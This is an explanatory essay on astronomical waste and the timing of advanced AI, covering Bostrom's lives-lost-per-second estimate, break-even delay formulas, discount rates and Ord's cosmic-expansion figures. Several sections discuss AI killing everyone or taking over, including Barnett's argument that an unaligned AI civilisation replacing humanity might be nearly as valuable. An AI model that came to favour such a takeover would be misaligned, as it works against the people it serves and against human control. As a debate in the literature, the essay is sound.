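# Astronomical waste: what delaying advanced AI costs compared with extinction

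## The two losses being compared

Astronomical waste is the value lost because stars and other resources go unused until a civilisation settles space. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2003 paper, where he estimated how many possible lives are lost with each second of delay. He compared this loss with the loss of the entire future if humanity dies out first, and the comparison has since become part of the argument over how fast to build advanced AI.

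AI could change the size of both losses. AGI (artificial general intelligence) would match people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence would far exceed them. A superintelligence might cure most diseases and bring forward technological maturity, when a civilisation has nearly all the technology that physics allows, including the means to settle space. It might also kill everyone. Slowing its development postpones the benefits, and some people who would have enjoyed them die in the meantime, but continuing without a slowdown leaves less time to make it safe. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reduces the usual argument for a slowdown to two steps. The first is that lowering the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects, even slightly, is worth far more than faster progress, because the catastrophe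 would destroy nearly all future value while faster progress only brings maturity a little closer. The second is that delaying AGI lowers that risk.

Writers use "astronomical waste" for two different losses. Bostrom meant the loss from starting late, but as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out, later authors often mean the loss from never starting. The researcher Carl Shulman, for example, wrote of the waste if an asteroid made humanity extinct. The entry suggests calling this larger loss "astronomical stakes". Bostrom's meaning is more useful here because the argument depends on distinguishing the two losses.

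### Expected value, and whose value it is

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying £100 has an expected value of £10, even though it pays either £100 or nothing.

The universe is roughly 10 billion years old, so according to an argument on the EA Forum, there is no reason to expect its usable potential to decay by more than about one part in 10 billion a year. A decade's delay then wastes a billionth of what humanity could achieve. Over the same decade, a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that destroys all of that potential is an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much. The billionth lost to delay may still contain a staggering number of lives, which is why delay looks like a huge loss when measured in lives even though it is a very small share of the total.

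Both ways of counting assume that possible people matter. On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, no matter who has it, so someone who might be born in a million years counts as much as someone alive today. Extinction then prevents every life that could have followed, while a delay prevents a small fraction of them.

On a person-affecting view, what matters is the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway. Creating an extra happy person is not a benefit in itself, because nobody would have missed out had that person never existed. Extinction is still terrible on this view, since it kills some eight billion people, but the absence of their possible descendants adds nothing to the loss. Delay becomes much more serious, because people who die in the meantime miss whatever advanced AI might have done for them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom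 2026), which models when to launch superintelligence on a person-affecting view, gives a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive.

### Extinction, existential risk and hazard rates

An existential risk is a risk that something will destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently deprive it of most of its potential. Extinction is one form, and a permanent worldwide tyranny would be another, even with billions of people living under it.

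Matthew Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that AI might cause human extinction without causing an existential catastrophe. An asteroid would leave a lifeless or barely habitable planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps settle the cosmos. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement, which would be a disaster for the people killed but would leave the long future of Earth-originating intelligence intact. One reply is that AI systems might have no conscious experience, in which case their civilisation would contain nothing of value. Barnett answers that biology has no special claim to moral worth. His argument also requires the successors' future to be good, and conscious machines could still build a poor one. These questions matter little on a person-affecting view, where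 being killed by an AI is as bad as being killed by an asteroid.

A delay that never ended would also count as an existential catastrophe if superintelligence is the only route to most of humanity's potential. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a pseudonymous post from November 2026, wolajacy argues that a pause would probably break the investment boom that drives AI and be very hard to reverse, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Katja Grace, who wants dangerous AI development stopped soon, finds this worry baffling. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares it to meeting someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She reasons that people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable. Neither gives a probability that a pause would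 become permanent, which the calculation would need. Even a small chance of this belongs with the losses from extinction, because a permanent pause would also remove the whole future.

The hazard rate of a persistent danger is the chance per year that it causes a death or catastrophe, given that this has not happened yet. Someone facing a constant hazard of 1% a year has a 37% chance of surviving a century. The average time until death is one divided by the rate, here 100 years. Bostrom uses this arithmetic to estimate how long people might live if medicine could halt ageing. Healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, and anyone who kept that rate for life could expect to live roughly another 1,400 years. By the same arithmetic, a civilisation facing a constant 0.1% annual hazard of catastrophe has about a 9.5% chance of suffering one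 within a century.

Launch risk is the probability that deploying superintelligence at a given date kills everyone. People face it only once, at launch, however long they have waited.

### The break-even rule

Suppose humanity has a probability p of reaching a very good future if it goes ahead now, and each year of delay removes a fraction f of that future's value. After D years, the future is worth 1 − fD of what it would have been. Suppose also that waiting raises the probability of getting there by g. The delay has the higher expected value when

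(p + g) × (1 − fD) > p

which rearranges to

g > fD × (p + g)

The term p + g is the probability of success after the delay. Since it cannot exceed 1, a gain larger than D times f is always enough, and when success is already likely, the gain must be nearly that large. The break-even rule is therefore that a delay of D years is worthwhile when it raises the probability of reaching the future by more than about D times f. The fall in extinction probability that exactly offsets the loss from a delay is its break-even risk reduction.

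The increase in the chance of success needed to justify a delay depends heavily on f, as two made-up values show. If each year of delay removes a millionth of the future's value, a ten-year delay has to raise the chance of success by 0.001 percentage points. If each year removes a hundredth, the same delay has to raise it by about ten percentage points.

Suppose ten years of safety work would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 15%. If an immediate and certain good future has a value of 1, launching at once has an expected value of 0.80. If f, the fraction of that value lost per year of delay, is one in a million, waiting is worth just under 0.85, and the gain from safety is thousands of times the loss from delay. If f is one in a hundred, waiting is worth 0.85 × 0.90, or 0.765, so the delay is a mistake. The same five-point reduction in risk would justify waiting about 59,000 years in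 the first case and just under six years in the second.

The higher value is plausible because it is close to the 0.8% of living people who die each year, which is one reason the person-affecting view leads to such different advice from the total view. Barnett's preferences suggest a similar range. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but refuse a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. By the break-even rule, someone with both preferences treats a year's delay as losing between about 0.1% and 10% of what is at stake, which is far more than one in a million.

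Safety work usually makes progress gradually, so the more practical question is when to stop waiting. Suppose the launch risk is 20% now and each year of waiting removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The risk falls to 18% after one year, 16.2% after two and about 7% after ten. Each year reduces the risk by less than the year before, so waiting makes sense until another year's gain no longer makes up for the loss from delay. With f at one in a hundred, the best wait is seven years, which leaves a launch risk of 9.6%. With f at one in a million, it is 94 years, which leaves a risk of about one in 100,000. Making the loss from delay ten thousand times smaller lengthens the best wait only about thirteenfold, because the gains from waiting shrink so quickly. Both answers ignore every other danger humanity might face while it waits, and 94 years of steady safety progress is a generous assumption.

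The dispute is also about g, how much safety a delay adds. If g is zero, delay is not worthwhile on any view that counts it as a loss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. With current models to study, he believes, an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. Barnett thinks delay would not meaningfully lower a risk that he already considers very low. He points out that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them at scale and fixed what went wrong. A commenter on the essay, titotal, accepted the point about learning from use but observed that society finds it harder to adapt when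 change is very fast. That reply has some force, because learning by trial and error takes time and a slower rollout provides more of it. The comparison with aviation also fits poorly with a launch that might kill everyone, because no one would be left to correct the mistake.

### Who invokes each loss in late 2026

People who want AI development slowed or stopped mostly cite the risk of extinction. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, expect human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. The institute's president, Nate Soares, gives better than even odds that humanity does not have ten years left, Gioino reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). In *We Won't Know the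 Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50%. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a member of OpenAI's board, wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases Christiano as saying that pressing ahead at full speed has a 50% chance of ending disastrously, though a disaster need not mean that everyone dies. Grace calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" beside those of underregulating. Barnett and wolajacy stress what would be lost in a slowdown, and Bostrom has been publicising the potential benefits to living people. In November, IBTimes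 UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) covered his suggestion that advanced AI could raise life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years. Amodei invokes both losses. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits while building it too fast would be reckless. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to his call to slow down, as Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei still rejects a full stop, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

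## Bostrom's 2003 calculation of lives lost to delay

Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the fact that stars are burning and nobody is using their energy. To set a lower bound on the number of human lives lost to delay, Bostrom counted the stars in our part of the universe and estimated how many people each could support.

### The stars and the computers

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars in Bostrom's estimate. (That is a one followed by 13 zeros, or ten trillion.) An advanced civilisation might build planet-sized computers around each star and run them on its light. Bostrom borrowed an estimate that such machinery could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and he put the processing power of a human brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second. If a computer that does what a brain does also has the brain's experiences, the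 supercluster could support this many human minds at once:

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means losing 10³⁸ lives. A century lasts about three billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. The EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste gives 10²⁸ a second from the same three inputs. That figure is about right, but the entry's printed calculation leaves out the division by the length of a life.

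Some readers will doubt that a computer could be a person, so Bostrom also did the calculation for biological humans. Suppose 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than now live on Earth, could live around an average star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would mean the loss of over 10¹³ lives, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today.

The star count is the most certain of these inputs. The 10⁴² figure is a projection for a machine that nobody knows how to build, but it is less extravagant than it looks. It implies 10²⁵ minds per star, and a star as bright as the Sun would give each mind about 38 watts, roughly twice what a living brain uses. Most stars are much dimmer than the Sun, so the actual power per mind would be lower. The brain figure is cautious, if anything, because with a lower one the same computer could run more minds.

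A bigger uncertainty is whether everything that matters morally about a brain, including consciousness, depends on how the brain functions and not on what it is made of. The computer version requires this assumption. If it is wrong, the 10²⁹ falls to zero and only the biological figure is left. Bostrom also assumes that the lives would be worth living. He considers this a modest assumption, since a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably make life in it at least tolerable. He also writes as if settlers could occupy the whole supercluster at once, although it is more than 100 million light years across and the universe would keep expanding as they travelled.

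The two versions differ by a factor of about a thousand trillion. This doesn't trouble Bostrom, because even the smaller number is large enough for his argument. A stronger reason not to worry about the difference appears in the next step.

### Why the lesson is safety and not speed

Bostrom argues that these figures do not make a case for haste, because they leave out the chance that humanity never settles space at all. Taken alone, they seem to favor haste, since even on the biological count, bringing settlement forward by one second would add more than ten trillion lives, a gain few charities could match.

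Suppose a settled supercluster supports N lives a year and stays usable for L years. The whole future then contains N × L lives. Starting D years late costs N × D of them, since the stars burn down whether or not anyone is there to use them. Raising the chance of success by g adds g × N × L lives in expectation. So the delay is worthwhile when

g × N × L > N × D

or, dividing both sides by N,

D < g × L

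The number of lives, N, cancels out, so only the length of the future, L, matters. It makes no difference whether N comes from computers or from biological people. Galaxies last for billions of years, so L is more than a billion years, and 1% of L is more than 10 million years. This is why Bostrom claims that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. In the break-even rule, this corresponds to a yearly loss f of less than one in a billion.

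The break-even rule implies that the figure is a minimum. For example, a delay that raised the chance of success from 50% to 51% would be worthwhile even if it lasted nearly 20 million years.

In Bostrom's argument, the losses from delay and from extinction are both astronomical. Safety matters more because a hundredth of a billion years is far longer than any delay people could plausibly cause, and real delays last years or decades. He concludes that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else. Barnett retells the argument as a comparison between 10²³ future lives and the few billion that faster technology might save, which makes the case for safety seem to rest only on the size of the future.

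If safety improves gradually, nobody following Bostrom's reasoning would wait 10 million years, because the safety gains would become too small to justify more delay long before then. In the earlier example, where a 20% launch risk falls by a tenth each year, setting f at one in a billion makes the best wait 160 years, by which time the risk is about one in 100 million.

Bostrom's argument depends on two contestable premises: that a life in the distant future counts as much as a life today, and that an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of essentially everything that would have come later.

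### If later lives count for less

A discount rate reduces the value of a life by a fixed percentage for each year it lies in the future. At 0.1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for 37% of a life today, and a life 10,000 years from now counts for about 1/22,000 of one.

This changes the price of delay completely. A delay of one year moves settlement, and everything that follows from it, one year further off. Every later life then loses another 0.1% of its weight, and so does the future as a whole. The yearly loss f is simply the discount rate, however many stars there are and however long they last. If r is the discount rate, the longest delay that a gain of g can justify is roughly

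D = g ÷ r

At a rate of 0.1% a year, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth about ten years of delay (0.01 ÷ 0.001), and at 1% it is worth one year. The table gives some lower rates and the best wait in the example of a 20% launch risk.

| Discount rate per year | Delay that one percentage point buys | Best wait in the example | Launch risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a billion-year future | 10 million years | 160 years | about 1 in 100 million |
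| 0.0001% | 10,000 years | 94 years | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 years | 51 years | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 29 years | about 1 in 100 |

Bostrom remarks that his conclusion could accommodate some discounting, which is fair for his claim about how much delay wastes. At 0.1% a year, only stars that settlers could reach within several thousand years would count for much, but that small part of one galaxy contains millions of stars, so each year of delay still wastes an enormous number of lives. His claim that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years holds only if the discount rate is below about a billionth a year, which in practice means no discounting. His broader advice, that even the slightest effect on the odds of survival outweighs any effect on timing, also fails at 0.1%, because a ten-year delay would have to improve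 those odds by a full percentage point to be worthwhile.

Should anyone who holds the total view discount at all? Utilitarians mostly refuse to do it for time alone, on the ground that pain in the year 3000 will hurt just as much as pain now. A more respectable reason is that the people in question may never exist. If humanity faces a constant yearly chance of extinction, later years are worth less because fewer possible futures reach them, and the arithmetic is the same as for a discount rate. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year for this purpose. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay defending the priority of the long-term future, another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. With Ng's figure, one percentage point buys a century or more. (Whether the danger would really stay constant for ever is a separate question, which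 the table ignores.)

Someone who cannot choose between the two rates should average the lifespans they imply rather than the rates themselves. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity lasts a thousand years on average, and with 0.01% it lasts 10,000. If each rate is equally likely, the expected future is 5,500 years long, and one percentage point of that is 55 years. The effective rate is 0.018%, much nearer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. *The discount rate is not zero* notes that the climate economist Martin Weitzman established the general result that the lowest plausible rate determines the average over long periods.

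Averaging over the possible discount rates helps Bostrom's argument a great deal. If there is a 1% chance that humanity gets through its dangerous period and lasts a billion years, the expected future is at least 10 million years long. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point then adds 100,000 expected years, even if Stern is right in the other 99% of cases. The averaging makes sense when the rate stands for a chance of extinction, because every possibility can be measured in years lived. Someone unsure whether later lives matter less in themselves has no agreed scale on which to average, so the method may not work.

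### If AI takes humanity's place

Barnett's catastrophe of replacement calls Bostrom's other premise into question, since the machines that killed everyone might go on to settle space themselves. The idea fits into the formula easily. Call an AI unaligned if it does not share human preferences, and let s be the value of a future run by unaligned AI as a share of the value of a future run by people. Preventing a takeover then rescues only 1 − s of the future, so the longest worthwhile delay becomes

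D = g × (1 − s) × L

Suppose a future under AI takeover would be 99% as good as one without it. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of up to 0.01 × 0.01 × 1 billion years, or 100,000 years. In the running example, the best wait falls from 160 years to 116. Making extinction a hundred times less bad has so little effect because the loss from delay was already very small.

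On the total view, then, haste is justified only if s is extremely close to 1 or above it. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argued that it plausibly could be. He points out that even a machine that turns the universe into paperclips, a common picture of a worthless AI future, might enjoy making them, much as people enjoy owning luxury watches, and on the total view the enjoyment is what counts. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, which suggests that consciousness evolved more than once. Several leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and sophisticated AI systems could presumably process information in the same way.

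Human control might turn out rather badly on the total view. Few people are total utilitarians, and apart from wanting children, few show much desire to add conscious beings to the universe. When they do, it is usually for another purpose, as with farm animals. Most people also want to leave wild places as they are, whereas an AI without that attachment might build data centres on protected land and fill them with happy minds. Barnett adds that developers train AI systems largely on human writing, so even unaligned ones will probably absorb human moral concepts. He concludes that work to align AI could be good or bad on the total view, and that neither is clearly more likely.

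The essay quotes an earlier, less hopeful passage by Paul Christiano. He wrote that people who would be glad to hand over to AI tend to think of it as humanity's child, but that a corporation is just as good a comparison. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising something like profit.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that someone who sets out to create good lives will get vastly more of them from a given amount of computing power than someone who creates them as a by-product of economic activity. On the total view, the value of the future therefore depends almost entirely on how much computing power goes to those trying to create good lives. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans, given time to reflect, to converge on values close to his own. He expects less of AI systems that had seized power, since training might have left them with messy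 and peculiar goals. Barnett answered that an AI which gives itself intense pleasure for selfish reasons adds as much wellbeing as an altruist who creates that pleasure in others. This is true for the same amount of pleasure, but it does not address Greenblatt's point that purely selfish beings have little reason to create more beings.

Another researcher, Rohin Shah, offered a toy model in the same discussion. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and people hold a thousand of them, including total utilitarianism. In a human-run future, utilitarian values get a thousandth of the weight. An AI that picked its values at random from the million would give them a millionth on average, a thousand times less. This result depends on the assumption that the pick is random, and Barnett argues that training on human text makes it far from random. If there were a 50% chance that an AI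 inherited the human mix of values, s would be about a half. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of 5 million years.

Barnett asked whether Shah would be equally worried about the next generation of humans, whose values nobody knows either. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, so human values can evidently change a lot. Shah agreed that such a change would be bad, but he expects to have more in common with future people than with an unaligned AI, because he shares much more background with them.

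Some scenarios would lower s, even below zero. One commenter on the 2024 essay suggested that fear and stress might be useful to intelligent machines at work, in which case an AI civilisation could contain a lot of suffering. If its future were as bad as a human one would be good, s would be −1, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of 20 million years. Dylan Richardson, responding to Barnett's 2026 essay, thought AI minds might be too strange to build a civilisation. He gave a 50% chance, which he called a random guess, that they would have only brief episodes of experience tied to particular tasks. Toby Tremlett raised the possibility that people could use AI to make a biological weapon before machines can look after themselves. If everyone died, the power stations would soon fail and the AI would stop running. That would be extinction in Bostrom's original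 sense, and s would be zero.

### Ignorance does not make the two futures equal

Barnett's fallback is that nobody has good evidence either way. A commenter on *The standard case for delaying AI* objected that, without evidence, it was a very strong claim that an AI civilisation would be comparable in value to a human one. Barnett replied that the uncertainty was symmetric, since an AI civilisation could be far better or far worse, and that the right response was to suspend judgement.

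But the calculation needs only the average value of the AI future relative to the human one, and an average of exactly 1 is a very specific belief. Suppose someone who is almost undecided gives a 51% chance that the AI future would be half as good as the human one and a 49% chance that it would be one and a half times as good. The average is 0.99, so one percentage point of takeover risk is worth 100,000 years of delay. If the two probabilities are swapped, the average becomes 1.01 and the total view favours the takeover. Because the future at stake is so long, even a slight leaning produces a strong recommendation. That may be a reason to distrust the formula, but it doesn't support the idea that the AI question is neutral.

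David Denkenberger made a version of this argument to Barnett. He wrote that treating replacement as only a local disaster requires the two futures to be equal to within one part in a billion. On the figures used here, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk justifies a one-year delay unless s is within one part in ten million of 1.

Barnett's best argument was his reply that Denkenberger was assuming that people who prevent a takeover now will keep control for billions of years. If they only delay an inevitable transition, they gain some extra time in charge of the Earth, which is nothing on a cosmic scale. He says anyone making a claim about the far future has to show that the effect lasts, and hardly anyone believes such claims about housing policy or war.

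Denkenberger agreed that humanity would probably lose control eventually, but said the stakes would still be astronomical if the probability were 99%, or even 99.9999999%. His argument holds at 99% but fails at the higher figure. If the AI future would be half as good as the human one, and preventing a takeover now has a 1% chance of making a lasting difference, then reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point justifies a delay of 50,000 years. If that chance is one in a billion, the same reduction justifies a delay of less than two days. An enormous number of lives would still depend on the outcome, as Denkenberger says, but this has to be compared with the enormous number that depends on each day of delay.

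Another argument for waiting does not depend on s. A commenter called calebp argued that people who keep control can still hand the universe to AI later if they decide that AI would make better use of it, but cannot take control back once they have lost it. On the total view, keeping that option open for a century of reflection sacrifices only a ten-millionth of a billion-year future. Barnett objected that this gives arbitrary priority to human values, and that the present generation would die of old age in the meantime. Those deaths are a serious loss, but they weigh heavily only on a person-affecting view. A better objection is Greenblatt's observation that the option is worth only as much as the choices people would make with it.

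They might not choose well. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects the future to be less than 10% as good as the best one feasible. If he is right, an AI could do much better than people, as well as worse. A delay could also be worthwhile on the total view without lowering the risk of extinction, because making the human future 1% better is worth the same 10 million years of delay as raising the chance of having it from 99% to 100%.

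Barnett suspects that most people who want to delay AI are motivated by attachment to the human species rather than by the total view. Some of his critics say as much. One wrote that people have no guide to what matters except their own values, which AI will not share. Anyone who thinks this way can set s at zero and keep all 10 million years, but they are no longer counting wellbeing impartially. Someone who does count it impartially can still favour delay, provided they expect the AI future to be even slightly worse on average and do not discount.

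That last condition matters because discounting and replacement together shorten the best wait far more than either does alone. In the example with a 20% launch risk, the best wait is 29 years with a discount rate of 0.1%, and 116 years if an AI future is worth 99% of a human one. With both, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by two percentage points, which saves only 0.02% of the future's value. The delay loses 0.1% of that value, so the best choice is to launch at once.

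## Ord's estimates of what a year of delay removes

Bostrom needed only a rough minimum for how long the future could last, so he never calculated how much of that future a year's delay removes. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated from the expansion of the universe that the loss is about one part in five billion. He has also studied how the value of humanity's whole future changes when progress comes earlier or later. The change depends on what eventually ends that future, and in some cases a delay doesn't reduce its value.

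### Galaxies moving out of reach

The expansion of space is accelerating. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with the 54 other galaxies of its Local Group, but galaxies outside the group are receding, and the most distant recede fastest. A spacecraft or light signal that leaves today will never reach a sufficiently distant galaxy, because the gap ahead of it grows faster than it can travel. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) uses the term "affectable universe" for everything that humanity can still reach or influence. Its edge is about 16.5 billion light years away, and it contains some 20 billion galaxies. The observable universe is much larger, with a radius of 46.4 billion light years, but more than 95% of its galaxies are already out of reach. We can see them because their light set out long ago, when they were much closer.

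The edge is also closing in. A signal sent a year from now will get about one light year less far than a signal sent today, so the radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light year a year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, which means that when the radius falls by a small fraction, the volume falls by three times that fraction:

3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) = 1 ÷ 5.5 billion

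Ord rounds the yearly loss to one part in five billion. Galaxies are spread fairly evenly across huge distances, so the same share of them becomes unreachable each year. That is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars a second. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, nevertheless rejects a "grand strategy of haste", because what matters is the loss relative to everything that remains. Humanity would lose only 1% of the galaxies now within reach by waiting 50 million years, and about 20% by waiting a billion. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group would be left.

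Slower spacecraft would hardly change the percentage lost per year of delay. At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers could reach only a tenth as far and a thousandth as many galaxies, but the limit of their reach would also shrink a tenth as fast. Ord finds similar percentages for any speed down to about 2% of the speed of light, below which the arrangement of nearby galaxies starts to matter. Settlers slower than 0.2% of the speed of light might never escape the Milky Way. In that case the expansion of space would not reduce what they could reach, because the galaxy itself is not expanding.

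Paul Christiano had reached a similar figure in 2013 from the age of the universe, without any of this geometry. The EA Forum estimate of one part in 10 billion a year comes from him. If cosmic processes destroyed a millionth of the universe's potential every year, almost nothing would be left after 10 billion years, yet the sky is still full of stars. This reasoning could miss a process that started late, such as the acceleration of the expansion of space, which began when the universe was about 7.5 billion years old. Ord's calculation includes the acceleration and gives a loss about twice as large as Christiano's, which is close agreement for such different methods.

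### The price of ten years

On Ord's figure, a ten-year delay removes two billionths of the future. Its break-even risk reduction is therefore one in 500 million, or 0.0000002 percentage points. With Christiano's figure it is half that. In the example of a 20% launch risk that falls by a tenth each year, ten years of waiting lowers the risk by 13 percentage points, about 65 million times what the delay requires. A single percentage point would pay for some 50 million years, five times as long as Bostrom claimed. (The best wait in the example rises only from 160 years to 175, because the gains from safety work have nearly run out by then.)

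Benefits other than safety could also justify a delay. Ord points out that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it improved what civilisation achieved in each galaxy by one part in five billion, or if it made spacecraft faster by the same proportion. A third of that increase in speed would be enough, because the number of galaxies within reach rises with the cube of the speed.

Ord's figure counts the galaxies that humanity can no longer reach, but not the unused starlight in all the other galaxies, which mattered to Bostrom. Ord considers this a minor loss, because stars will turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter falling towards a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. A civilisation that could exploit that, or some equally efficient source, would lose little by not using the starlight. It might even choose to wait, because computers need less energy to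 erase information when their surroundings are colder. In 500 billion years, the same energy could in principle power a trillion times as much computing. Ord warns that hardware may never work at such temperatures, but if it did, a civilisation that started late would lose little apart from the galaxies that had moved out of reach in the meantime.

### What could make the loss larger

The one-in-five-billion figure assumes that humanity has the affectable universe to itself. If other civilisations are also settling space, a late start gives them territory that humanity could have had. Suppose rivals surround us, everyone travels at close to the speed of light, and the two sides will meet in T years. Ignoring the expansion of space, humanity's region will then have a radius of T light years. Each year that humanity waits moves the frontier half a light year towards Earth, so the share of the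 region lost is

3 × 0.5 ÷ T

If the meeting is 500 million years away, a year's delay removes about one part in 330 million, about 15 times Ord's figure. To make up for that loss, a ten-year delay has to improve the odds of survival by one in 33 million, which is still very little. The yearly loss reaches one in a million only if the meeting is 1.5 million years away, and 0.1% only if it is 1,500 years away.

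Such rivals could already be on their way to Earth without astronomers having seen them. Ord calculates that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light would already have covered half the distance to Earth when it first became visible, and one expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive very soon after it became visible. But the universe is billions of years old, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if rivals arrived within the next few thousand years.

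Ord's calculation also relies on the standard model of cosmology, which could be wrong. In that model, dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps the same density as space expands. If its density grew instead, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, and humanity would have less time to use what it reached. Even if that happened 10 billion years from now, a year's delay would remove only a few parts in 10 billion. If the acceleration stopped, there would be no limit on how many galaxies people could eventually reach, so delay would no longer put any out of reach.

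A shorter human future would change the estimate far more than any of the considerations above. According to Ord, the typical species lasts about a million years. If humanity stayed on Earth and lasted that long, one year would be a millionth of its future, 5,000 times the share that cosmic expansion removes. A year's delay would remove that much only if it actually shortened humanity's future by a year.

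### The future as a curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the future as a curve. Its height at any date is the value humanity is producing per year at that date, and the area under it is the total value of the future. On the total view, the height is the combined wellbeing of everyone alive at the time. Benefits add to the height when people enjoy them. In a forum discussion, *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, Ord gives the example of a stable utopia set up 100 years from now. Setting it up would be immensely important, but its value appears on the curve over the years in which people live there.

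The method works for any view that allows value to be added up year by year. It would not work for someone who judges a future by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, because that average depends on all periods at once. Ord applies no discount rate.

If all progress happened a year earlier, in science, technology, the economy, institutions and moral attitudes, the curve would keep its shape but shift one year to the left. Whether the area under it would grow or shrink depends on what happens at its far end.

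Suppose, for illustration, that a year at today's level is worth 1 and a year near the end of humanity's future is worth 1,000. Suppose also that something external sets the end date, such as the death of the Sun or an asteroid that nobody can deflect. Advancing progress by one year then replaces a year at today's level with a year at the late level, because humanity reaches its final state a year sooner and the end date doesn't change. The gain is 1,000 − 1 = 999.

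Progress might also bring humanity's end forward. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay by Ord, gives the example of a technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after it is discovered. Nuclear war and the exhaustion of resources could work in a similar way. In such cases, advancing progress by a year makes every later year, including the last, come a year sooner. Humanity loses one year at today's level, so it is worse off by 1. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, which gets the listener to the best songs sooner but means hearing one song fewer.

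In general, if the level today is v₀ and the level at the end is v₁, moving all progress forward by D years changes the total by about

(v₁ − v₀) × D if the end date is fixed

−v₀ × D if the end date moves with progress

A delay reverses the signs. In the example, putting everything back by a year costs 999 if the end date is fixed and gains 1 if it moves. If the late level is no better than today's, the delay costs nothing even with a fixed end. (For anyone who thinks the world currently contains more bad than good, v₀ is negative, and losing a year at today's level is an improvement.)

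Ord thinks economists have missed this because they usually model progress as continuing forever. In such a model, people can always bring forward the following year's benefits, so no year is ever lost. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme whose debts never fall due. Discounting also hides the problem, because it gives the final years almost no weight.

### Not knowing how the future ends

Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He claims that the historical evidence, however good, cannot settle whether faster progress is desirable. Progress has made lives longer, freer and more prosperous, but those gains don't show whether it is also bringing the end closer.

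Uncertainty about the ending does not leave the question evenly balanced, though. If q is the probability that the end date is fixed, a year's delay has an expected cost of

q × v₁ − v₀

Delay is a loss whenever q is larger than v₀ ÷ v₁. If late years are ten times as valuable as present ones, any chance of a fixed end above 10% makes delay a loss. If humanity might spread to billions of worlds, the total view could make late years a billion times as valuable, and then almost any chance of a fixed end is enough. The possibility that delay is a net gain therefore matters most to people who expect the future to be only modestly better than the present, or who do not count additional people as a benefit.

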